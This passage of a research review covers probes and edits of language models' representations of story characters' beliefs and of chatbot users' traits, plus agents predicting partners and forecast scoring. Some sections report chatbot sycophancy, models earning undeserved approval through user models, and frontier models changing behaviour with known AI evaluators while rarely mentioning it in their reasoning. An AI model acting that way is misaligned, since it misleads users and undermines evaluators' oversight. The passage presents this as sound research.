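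The coin has to give the same result for a name in the training stories and the test stories, so that a probe can score well by memorising. Bortoletto and colleagues instead shuffled the labels at random across all their stories. Nothing can predict a label that was shuffled independently for each test story, so even a probe with an enormous memory would score at chance. Their probes did score at chance, which they take as evidence that the probes had not picked up accidental patterns. Their other check is better because it left the probes less room to memorise. They reduced the activations to far fewer main dimensions, and the probes kept most of their accuracy.

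Controls matter more as probes become more powerful. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes for the answer a reasoning model will eventually give. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and a probe that could combine activations from many tokens was right 88% of the time. As a control, the paper also trained the more powerful probe on random labels.

Real conversations may call for such probes. *Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used dialogues in which two people negotiated over food, water and firewood. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, linear probes correctly identified both negotiators' mental states in at most 4% of the dialogues. A second language model, trained to answer questions from the first one's activations, was correct for 46%. The second model could have made many of the inferences itself, since it received activations from the entire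 dialogue. Jafari and colleagues also steered the first model by adjusting its activations to strengthen the information about mental states, and its replies then won 67% of comparisons with its ordinary ones.

### Four criteria for a belief

Even a probe that passes these checks may have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. They wrote the criteria for what a model itself treats as true, but the criteria are easy to adapt to what the model thinks Noor believes.

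| Criterion | What it requires | Adapted to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Readings match what Noor would think in simple stories |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent and survive rewording | A high reading for "Noor thinks it is oat milk" comes with a low one for "Noor thinks it is not oat milk" |
| Uniformity | The same readout works across different subjects | A probe trained on stories about cafés also works on stories about offices |
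| Use | The model's output depends on the representation in the way it should depend on a belief | Changing the reading changes what the model expects Noor to say or do |

All four come in degrees, and none is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was trained on sentences without negations and could tell true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time. On negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences. The probe had evidently detected a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

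Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd. But many other properties are just as consistent as truth. "Most people in the West believe this" is roughly as coherent as "this is true", so a probe could detect one when researchers wanted the other.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four criteria to what models themselves treat as true. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports the criterion of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads.

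The evidence on beliefs that models attribute to others is more limited. Probes are fairly accurate in larger models, and several edits have changed answers in the intended way. The sensitivity to random tokens counts against coherence, because coherent beliefs should survive irrelevant changes. Uniformity is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues both relied on BigToM's short stories, and the same probes may not work on a novel, a meeting transcript or a conversation with the person being modelled.

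### Do language models have a theory of mind?

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that we shouldn't attribute beliefs of any kind to language models because all they do is predict the next word. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet we keep track of the truth in many areas because doing so helped us reproduce. A model could likewise keep track of who knows what because that improves its predictions.

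*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds a philosophical defence, arguing that some mental states are lean, meaning that a system has one if it has a state that plays the right role, whether or not any experience comes with it. If a language model has a state that plays the role of a belief, it has a belief in this lean sense. The same reasoning applies to theory of mind. A model that works out what Carla saw, keeps Anna's mistake separate from the facts and uses both to answer questions is doing what false-belief tests were meant to measure. The "beer" experiment makes it hard to dismiss this as word association, because no association between Carla, cups and coffee would lead to beer.

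Some critics deny that language models can reason about mental states, for example because the models have no body or social life. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) calls this position axiomatic rejection. Because its holders decide the question in advance, results from probes can't count for or against it.

Critics who accept the experiments can argue more convincingly that looking up which drink goes with Carla and the cup is a useful but general skill, not one specific to minds. People also have to deal with others who lie, forget, guess or pretend, but nobody in the stories about Bob, Carla and Anna does. Most people also wouldn't lose track of what Noor believes because of ten stray tokens. Defenders can point out that people got 17% of Trott and colleagues' passages wrong, so imperfect performance doesn't rule out a theory of mind.

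The internal evidence supports the limited conclusion that models with several billion parameters or more can work out who knows what in short, simple stories, and that they use the result. The evidence that this ability carries over to unfamiliar situations is poor, which matters more to someone working with an AI than whether the ability should be called "theory of mind".

### From belief to action

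Even a perfect reading of Noor's belief wouldn't tell us what she will do. Steele and colleagues say explicitly that their stories don't test the prediction of actions from beliefs. To get from one to the other, a model also needs Noor's goal and an assumption about how she chooses:

P(action) = Σ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief),

where the sum is over everything she might believe.

Suppose Noor missed the swap, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 that she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk and 0.1 that she thinks it contains almond milk. Suppose also that she pours with probability 0.95 if she thinks the milk is what the customer wants, and 0.1 if she thinks it isn't. If the customer ordered oat milk, the probability that she pours is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. The table also shows the result if the model's two probabilities are reversed.

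| Customer's order | Noor probably thinks it is oat milk | Noor probably thinks it is almond milk |
|---|---|---|
| Oat milk | 0.865 | 0.185 |
| Almond milk | 0.185 | 0.865 |
| Either | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The same belief can therefore make pouring likely or unlikely, and it makes no difference if the customer will accept either milk.

Models can fail to predict what a character will do even when they correctly identify what the character believes. Zhu and colleagues report that an early version of Claude answered 82% of questions about a mistaken character's belief correctly, but only 28% of questions about what the character would do. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do about equally well on both kinds of question. Trott and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind in both people and models. Both were more likely to attribute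 a false belief when a passage ended with where a character "thinks" an object is than when it ended with where the character "looks" for it.

Correcting a model's answers about beliefs only partly corrects its predictions of actions. The vector that Bortoletto and colleagues computed from questions about beliefs raised the 13-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on actions in false-belief stories from 51% to 71%. The same vector raised its accuracy on beliefs to 94%.

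A predictive state has the opposite weakness. It would give the 0.865 directly, without requiring a decision about what Noor believes or wants, but it wouldn't give the reason. A second barista, Sam, might have seen the swap but seldom worry about such things, and also pour with probability 0.865. If someone says "that's almond milk", Noor will probably stop, while Sam will carry on. As with the busy and the distrustful person at the workbench, a predictive state can distinguish the two only if its tests include that remark.

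These stories also have fixed endings, and their characters, unlike a chatbot's users, never respond to the model. Researchers have probed chatbots, but mostly for users' traits, such as age, and less for what users will do next.

An experiment could read both belief and predicted action by varying both what Noor saw and what the customer ordered. If only the order changes, a probe for her belief should give the same reading, while a probe for her action should match the table. Editing the belief from "oat" to "almond" should make the model expect her to pour less often when the customer wants oat milk, more often when the customer wants almond milk, and as often as before when either will do. If the edit makes the model expect her to pour less often in all three cases, it has changed something other than Noor's belief.

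## Chatbots: reading and editing their model of the user

Chatbots adapt to the people who use them. Someone who asks how to hang a cabinet door may get a different answer if they mention their apprenticeship than if they mention their homework. A chatbot's user model is the part of its internal state that carries information about the user. Researchers have read user models, edited them and shown them to users.

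### A dashboard of assumptions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot that showed users its assumptions about them and let them change those assumptions. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old.

The researchers had no real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users of an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To read a trait, they added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last word. They trained a second set, the control probes, on activations at the end of the user's last message.

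To test whether the chatbot used this information, the researchers added a probe's direction to ten of its layers while it answered. They asked 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values of the trait, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which value, where guessing would be right half the time.

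| Trait | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes changed the answers more reliably. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes learned from activations the chatbot used to answer many kinds of request, rather than to name a user's trait. Some of the changes were unwelcome. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers steered its model of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

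The dashboard showed each user trait beside the chat, with the chatbot's confidence as a percentage. Users could set a trait to 0% or 100% and get a new answer. In a study, 19 people, mostly students and researchers, each planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the display and one with both the display and the controls.

After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched what participants reported 78% of the time. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard correctly showed that it had misclassified him as female.

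Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. When one participant set his status to "low", the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Participants rated their desire to see the user model 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. The group was small and educated, so it is a poor guide to how the public would react.

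### Traits or words

Viégas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, raised a doubt about these probes in a talk. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. The probe may be detecting the model's conclusion about the user, or only the mention of an expensive car. Testing it on a message from a mechanic about repairing a Rolls-Royce would help distinguish these explanations.

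Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the words alone give away. Garg trained a classifier on the words and short phrases in Chen and colleagues' conversations, without any activations from the chatbot. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the reading probes. Garg proposes judging a probe by the share of the available improvement it achieves,

*U* = (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*),

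where *s* is the probe's score, *f* is the score from the words alone and *c* is the best score possible. If a probe scores 0.94, the words alone give 0.92 and the ceiling is 1, then *U* is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. Because the invented users had instructions to make their traits show, Garg concludes that the accuracy figures neither establish a user model nor rule one out.

Chen and colleagues argued that their probes detected more than the user's choice of words, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. But the probes read the last word of an added sentence, and attention takes several layers to bring information there from the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if that information were only about the user's vocabulary.

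The steering results are better evidence, though adding a "female" direction might make words like "dress" more likely whoever the user is. Causal mediation analysis addresses this by testing whether a cue in the conversation affects the answer through the user model. Suppose a cue raises the probability that the chatbot suggests a dress from 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers keep the cue but reset the activations along the gender direction to their values without it. If the probability falls to 0.4, three quarters of the increase passed through that direction.

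Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found linear directions for the same four traits in several open chatbots and concluded that these directions help determine the chatbots' responses. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. Changes in an internal signal correlated with changes in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87. Together, these results make it likely that chatbots use their inferences about users, which the original probe accuracies could not show.

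### Revealed beliefs

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, judges readings of a chatbot's user model against the chatbot's revealed belief. This is what the chatbot's behaviour shows it to assume about the user, whether or not the assumption is true. The user's true traits are the wrong standard, as the example of the man who was offered dresses shows.

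To find the model's revealed belief about a user's trait, researchers add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the trait, such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" The model answers several times, and a second language model estimates the probability that each answer assumes a particular value of the trait. The revealed belief is the average of these estimates. If one answer gets a probability of 0.9 for "female" and another gets 0.5, the revealed belief in "female" is 0.7.

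Choi and colleagues judge a reading of the user model by two measures. Consistency is how often the reading matches the revealed belief. Control is how often an edit that changes the reading to a chosen value also changes the revealed belief to that value. They also track how closely the reading and the revealed belief move together during an edit, because a method could end at the right value but give misleading readings along the way.

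A follow-up question meant to reveal the model's belief about the user can itself create that belief. When Llama 3.1 was asked to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Of the requests tried on real conversations, only two avoided a strong bias of this kind, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for an obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model.

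### A decoder that answers questions

Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives another copy's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A linear probe reads one trait, but an engineer can ask the decoder various questions, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

Training the decoder required many examples where the model's assumption about the user was known. Choi and colleagues listed 80 traits, from gender to how often someone exercises, and generated hidden instructions that revealed a value for a trait, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children". They paired each instruction with user questions that called for that information. They kept a pair only if the model's answer revealed the intended belief, and did so more strongly than without the instruction. About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed for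 the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not copy the trait from the instruction.

They tested it on invented users who described themselves indirectly, for instance by mentioning a daily bowl of kimchi stew. They also tested it on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a survey. In PRISM, the decoder for the smaller model matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did.

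Neither figure is high for a question with two common answers, and the test included only conversations where both follow-up requests revealed the same gender. Still, the readings matched the model's assumption more closely than the truth, which is encouraging because readings of the user model should do so. The comparison with the probe was uneven because the probe received activations from five tokens, while the decoder received those for the user's whole last message.

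Asking worked much worse with the larger model. On the same kind of conversation, its decoder matched users' stated gender 47% of the time, while its answers to direct questions matched 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the question format. Because gender is a sensitive subject, a model may have learned not to state a guess about it while still acting on one.

The decoder, like the language model that read activations from negotiations, could be drawing its own conclusions about the user. To check whether it followed the chatbot's assumptions, Choi and colleagues identified small groups of neurons that pushed the chatbot towards treating a user as French, Indian or South Korean. When they amplified the 14 neurons for France, both the chatbot's answers and the decoder's shifted towards France, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. The decoder therefore responds to changes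 that affect the chatbot's behaviour, but it may still add inferences of its own.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that must pass the activations through a short list of concepts before answering. A person can inspect this list, which makes it easier to see what an answer was based on.

### Why one layer can be enough for reading but not for steering

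Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that read only layer 15 of the smaller model with one that read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the model's representation of the user. Much of what the early layers compute about the user is still in the residual stream at the middle layers.

To steer the model, they adjusted its activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder give a chosen answer, such as "male" instead of "female", then put the changed activations back into the model. With the decoder that read every layer, the model's behaviour usually changed to match the new answer. The model's behaviour changed much less with the decoder that read a single layer, even though that decoder's answer changed.

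One possible reason is that the model looks back at the user's message in every layer as it writes. An edit at layer 15 doesn't change the message's activations in earlier layers, so the model can still use them in its reply. This explanation is incomplete, because a third decoder failed in the same way even though it read the keys and values (the numbers through which later words retrieve information from earlier ones) in all layers.

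The search may also have found changes that affected only the decoder. Similarly, tiny changes to a picture can alter an image classifier's answer while a person sees no difference. The neuron edits fit this explanation, because the single-layer decoder followed the model's behaviour in those edits as well as the decoder for all layers did. It therefore read real changes correctly and was misleading mainly about changes designed to produce a particular reading. An engineer who edits a user model should check the result in the chatbot's later answers rather than in the decoder's output.

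### User models from ordinary conversations

Steering from one layer can work when the method learns where to write as well as where to read. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation. A learned matrix *A* compresses its activations *h* at one layer from about 4,000 numbers to 128,

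*v* = *A h*.

The second copy receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their likely income. A second matrix *B* maps the 128 numbers in *v* to a vector that is added to the second copy's activations, giving *h*′ + *B v*. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy gives each answer the same probability as a copy that has seen the conversation. The second copy gets all its information about this particular user through *v*, so *v* becomes a compact user model that researchers can read and overwrite.

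Holmov and colleagues trained this method on about 50,000 conversations and prompts, for 13 traits and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1, steering through *v* changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the target value. Directly steering the full activations changed 21%, and steering in random directions changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. The answers were to the same kind of multiple-choice question used in training, so the 78% overstates how much the edit would change ordinary replies. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of edits that changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story.

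The average of *v* over all conversations gives the model's default representation of the user. In all three models this was a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral person with harmless intentions, but confidence was high only for the intentions.

The method also exposed a weakness in earlier probes. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages where users stated their traits or gave stereotyped hints. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar messages but only about 0.4 at recovering the models' beliefs from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the same task. High accuracy on invented users is therefore a poor guide to how well a dashboard would work for real users.

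### When the user says otherwise

A user can try to correct the chatbot by saying who they are. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether the correction lasts. They built 14,000 conversations with three open models. In some, the user gave their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start and then raised six topics stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, a man asked Gemma 2 about clothing design.

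When the later topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what the user had said. In Llama 3.1, probes still recovered the stated trait more than 90% of the time after six rounds, but in OLMo 2 the figure for age fell to 67%. When the topics clashed with the user's introduction, all three models drifted towards the stereotype for gender, and some also drifted for other traits. Steering the activations with the probe's weights moved the user model back towards what the user had said.

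The probes were trained on the users' introductions, so Holmov and colleagues' result about stated traits is a reason for caution. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured how surprising each group's name was to the model, and asked it for advice that should depend on the trait.

User models can also change quickly when a different person takes over. In a few dozen invented conversations with a small Llama model, an age probe's estimate changed at once when the new user announced the switch, for example when a mother said she was replacing her child. Without an announcement, it usually changed within two turns. Mothers and young children use different words, so this speed may partly reflect how fast the vocabulary changed. Quick updating is useful when the user has changed, but the same flexibility lets a conversation about clothing design override what a man has said about himself.

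### What the user wants

A chatbot's assumptions about what users want are closer to expectations of what they will do than its assumptions about their age are. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to describe users who had written for personal advice, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions.

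Cheng and colleagues then had models score each request from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or is in the right. They trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. Some scores came from a model other than the one being probed, such as Gemini. A probe that predicts Gemini's score from Llama's activations shows what the text suggests, not necessarily what Llama assumes. Probes on the larger Llama model worked best when predicting that model's own scores.

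Steering against the assumption that users wanted validation or support made the models validate them less. For a similar reduction, it lowered a separate model's ratings of answer quality by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% for steering directly against sycophancy. Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers vaguer. The edits had little effect on factual errors, which often come from missing knowledge.

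Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' assumptions with what people want. For questions that implicitly sought reassurance, 94% of people who judged them as questions to another person thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement. Among people who imagined putting the same questions to an AI, 58% expected that kind of support. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. The first group judged a stranger's wishes and the second imagined their own, so the wording may account for some of the difference. People also expected more information from an AI than from a person in a test with more similar wording.

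If 54% of people who post such a question want support, steering the chatbot to assume that nobody does would replace one error with another. The chatbot needs a better estimate for each person, and applying the same correction to everyone can't provide that.

### Frontier models and the people who test them

Probes require access to a model's activations, so most of this work uses small open models. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) instead studied the behaviour of the leading commercial models. They gave Claude models tasks whose answers should not depend on the user, along with the names, email addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 people, some real and some invented.

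The models were, on average, 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they said they would when the user was a well-known AI figure. Their confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of their written reasoning traces, so reading the traces would rarely reveal the effect.

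The changes are small, and the study did not read activations, so it doesn't show whether a model recognizes a person through the same kind of user model it uses for age or income. But the results suggest that tests with invented users may miss how a model treats real ones, including the people who evaluate it.

### What an edit corrects

Steering experiments usually count an edit as successful if it shifts the model to a target the researchers chose, even if it replaces a true assumption about the user with a false one. To show that an edit corrects the model, researchers would have to start with users the model had misjudged and check that its new assumptions about them were right.

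Sometimes a chatbot's assumption about a user is correct, and the fault is in how it acts on that assumption. One woman in the dashboard study got better answers after she set her gender to male. The chatbot already had her gender right, and the edit made its user model false, so the problem to fix was how it treated women.

When Holmov and colleagues edited one user trait in Llama 3.1, the model's answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average, or for four or five traits per edit. Some of this may be reasonable, because someone with a university education is more likely to have a high income. It would be better to compare these changes with what real statistics justify than to expect no change. Yan and colleagues found that removing a cue's internal signal often suppressed its influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Their ability to remove one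 cue's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the trait.

Part of the difficulty may come from how chatbots represent users. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that representations of users' knowledge, intent, emotion and belief each occupy a small subspace with several dimensions, rather than all lying along one general user direction. If so, a single "expert" direction could be too crude. Steering a chatbot along it to treat a cabinetmaker as skilled might also make the chatbot assume that the cabinetmaker understands drug doses.

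People other than the user can also use these controls. A travel company could set every customer's status to "high" to steer them towards expensive hotels, and customers would see only the recommendations. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could use the readings to profile people. A dashboard that users can see and change protects users only if it also shows edits made by whoever runs the chatbot.

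### From who the user is to what they will do

Almost none of these readings predict what the user will do. Suppose a probe reads "beginner, 0.9" for the person hanging the cabinet door. The chatbot might expect them to follow its instructions exactly, to ask what a pilot hole is, or to give up and call a carpenter. The reading is consistent with all three, and correcting it to "experienced" would not show which one the chatbot had expected.

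The method of revealed beliefs could extend to forecasts of what a user will do next. If a chatbot explains pilot holes before the user asks about them, its answer suggests that it expects the question. Conversation records include users' next messages, so researchers could also train a probe on what users did next and score its predictions on new users.

Chatbot training may do little to encourage long-range forecasts, however. The Overcooked agents modelled their partners best when the partner's ability affected the agents' decisions over a whole episode, whereas much chatbot training scores one reply at a time. That training does encourage a model to predict how a human will rate its reply. Choi and colleagues argue that training on human ratings leads models to form user models, and that more accurate user models also make it easier to earn undeserved approval. Researchers could train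 a probe to detect whether a chatbot expects the user to approve of its answer, then test it on answers that are wrong but pleasing. Such a probe would read an expectation that the chatbot's training had rewarded.

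## Checking an AI's predictions against what its partner does

Most of the experiments so far compared readings of an AI with its own behaviour, or with facts about its partner such as age or speed. To check whether an expectation is right, researchers have to record it before the partner acts and then compare it with what the partner does. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of language-model agents doing housework in a simulator.

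### Two language models keeping house

Two language models, one playing a robot and the other a human, worked together on 1,000 tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. They could not send each other messages. The robot chose among 9 types of action, mostly moving around and rearranging objects. The simulated human had 14, because it could also clean, fill, pour and switch things on or off.

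Szlatincsán and colleagues varied what the agents shared while they were in the same room. The agents could see each other's actions (such as walking in the hallway), pool what they knew about where objects were, or do both. In half the runs, each agent also had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

When the agents shared nothing, the simulated human running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the right type of action for the robot 36.4% of the time. With both kinds of sharing, it was right 52.7% of the time. It did not get better at filling in the details, though. When it had the type right, it also named the right object or place 52.6% of the time without sharing and 51.5% with it. (Over all predictions, including those with the wrong type, this accuracy rose from 26.4% to 39.6%.)

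These scores count a prediction as correct if it matches either the partner's next action or the one already under way. An agent that sees the robot walking can therefore answer "navigate" without predicting what comes next. When Szlatincsán and colleagues counted only the next action, Gemini's accuracy on action type rose from 21.0% to 27.3%, so more than half of the original gain had come from recognising the current action. The best result was only 45.9%, from a Llama model that knew where everything was.

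Having to predict their partner's actions also lowered the agents' success rate at housework in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents committed too early to what they expected, and left jobs undone because they assumed the partner would do them. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the loss shrank steadily as its predictions improved, which fits this explanation. The Llama models showed no such pattern, and the instruction to predict also made the prompt longer, which may have caused some of the loss. A direct test would replace the agents' wrong predictions with correct ones and check whether the success rate recovers.

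### Predicting a partner from oneself

Pooling knowledge about objects improved Gemini's predictions of its partner's action type at least as much as seeing the partner did, even though the pooled knowledge included no direct information about what the partner was doing. For the larger Llama model, pooled knowledge helped only about a third to a half as much as seeing the partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Gemini predicts by self-projection: once both agents know where everything is, it can work out what it would do in the partner's place and expect the partner to do that.

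Predicting a partner from one's own policy would work unusually well in the experiment, because the partner was another copy of the same model. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that this method assumes both partners have the same abilities and habits. They recorded 15 people playing Overcooked and found that the players often departed from the course of action a planning program expected.

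Pairing different models could test whether an AI's wrong predictions come from projecting its own behavior onto its partner. If Gemini's wrong predictions about a DeepSeek partner mostly match what Gemini itself does in the same position, it is probably projecting. At the workbench, a robot that would always take the next part, because it never has glue on its hands, might make the same mistake and expect a person to take nearly every part too.

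### Scoring a probability

The agents in these experiments named a single action, so a lucky guess counted as much as a confident prediction. A model's confidence can partly indicate how accurate its predictions are, even for real people. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* describes a model called LongNAP that predicted what 20 people would do next on their phones, using a month of records from each. A language model rated how closely each predicted series of actions matched the real one, from 0 to 1. Of all the predictions, 17.1% scored at least 0.5, compared with 26% of those LongNAP was most confident about.

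A score of 0.5 is a lenient standard. In one example, a computer user kept switching between a cricket match and a page of experiment results. A prediction of what the user would do scored 0.52 even though it went wrong from the fifth of eight steps onwards.

Events with a yes-or-no outcome are easier to score. Suppose a probe on the workbench robot gives a probability of 0.9 that the person will accept a part, and gives the same reading before each of 100 offers. The person accepts 70. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Lower scores are better. For the forecast of 0.9 it is

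0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

A forecast of 0.7 would have scored 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21, which is 0.04 lower than the probe's 0.25. That gap is the square of the forecast's error, (0.9 − 0.7)². Always forecasting 0.5 also scores 0.25, whatever the partner does, so by this measure the probe's readings were no more useful than that constant forecast.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good. Suppose the person accepted 68 of 80 offers during assembly and 2 of 20 during gluing. A constant forecast of 0.7 is calibrated over the whole session, and so are forecasts of 0.85 during assembly and 0.1 during gluing. But the forecasts that vary by task are more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.12 compared with 0.21 for the constant forecast (lower is better).

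The number of offers also matters. If the partner had a 0.9 probability of accepting each offer, 70 or fewer acceptances out of 100 would be almost impossible. But 7 or fewer out of 10 would happen about 7% of the time, so that result wouldn't be enough to show that a forecast of 0.9 was wrong.

### Comparing the probe, the robot and the person

Because the 0.9 came from a probe, a bad score could mean either that the robot expects too much of the person or that the probe misreads the robot. To find out which, researchers need a third number, the probability that the robot's actions imply.

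Researchers can estimate the robot's expected probability of acceptance by changing the stakes. If an accepted part earned 1 point and a refused one lost 1 point during the 100 offers, offering was worthwhile at any probability above 0.5, so the robot would have made every offer whether it expected 0.9 or 0.7. If the researchers raise the loss to 5 points, offering is worthwhile only above 5/6, or about 0.83, so a robot that expects 0.9 will still offer the part and one that expects 0.7 will not. Trying several losses narrows the estimate further, since a robot that expects 0.9 should stop offering at a loss of 9 points and one that expects 0.7 at about 2.3.

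| Probe reads | Robot acts as though | Person accepts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% | The robot's expectation is wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70% | The probe is wrong |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 70% | The probe predicts the person better than the robot does, or the robot ignores an accurate forecast |

The last case can arise because a probe trained on what people did produces the forecast itself, or because the network contains an accurate forecast that doesn't affect its choice of action. Editing the activations and checking whether the arm moves differently would help separate these explanations.

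Working backwards from actions to a probability requires the right costs. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant, Gumbo, that watches a user's screen and decides when to interrupt with a suggestion. Its rule includes a cost that the workbench example left out, that of staying silent when the user would have wanted help. Rearranged, the rule is to interrupt when

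*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *N*),

where *B* is the benefit of a welcome suggestion, *F* the cost of an unwelcome one and *N* the cost of withholding a welcome one. With *B* = 1, *F* = 5 and *N* = 0, the threshold is 0.83, as before. If the robot's training also taught it to avoid missed chances, so that *N* is 2, the threshold falls to 0.625. A robot that expects 0.7 would then keep offering, and researchers who had forgotten *N* would conclude that it expected more than 0.83.

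To catch this, the researchers could add a control in which the robot passes parts to a machine that it has watched accept 70% of several hundred parts. If the robot keeps offering parts to the machine at a loss of 5 points, its penalties differ from the ones the researchers assumed.

### Predictions that widen when the person departs from them

Some robots run a check of this kind on themselves. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a small flying robot an explicit model of a person walking across a room. The model assumes that the person is heading for a known place and prefers steps that lead there directly. The probability of a step *u* from position *x* is proportional to

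exp(*β Q*(*x*, *u*)),

where *Q* measures how good the step is for reaching that place. If *β* is 0, the person is equally likely to step in any direction. If *β* is large, they almost always take the best step. Earlier researchers had treated *β* as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treated it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and had the robot re-estimate it from every step the person took.

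Suppose, as a simplified case, that the person can only step towards the shelf or away from it. Under high confidence, the model gives a step towards the shelf a probability of 0.95, and under low confidence 0.5. The robot starts out 90% sure that high confidence is justified, so it forecasts a step towards the shelf with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Then the person steps away. That step was ten times as likely under low confidence, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of high confidence fall from 9 to 0.9, and the forecast for the next step falls to 0.71. After a second step away, it falls to 0.54. The robot still doesn't know where the person is going, but its forecast is now less certain, so it leaves more room.

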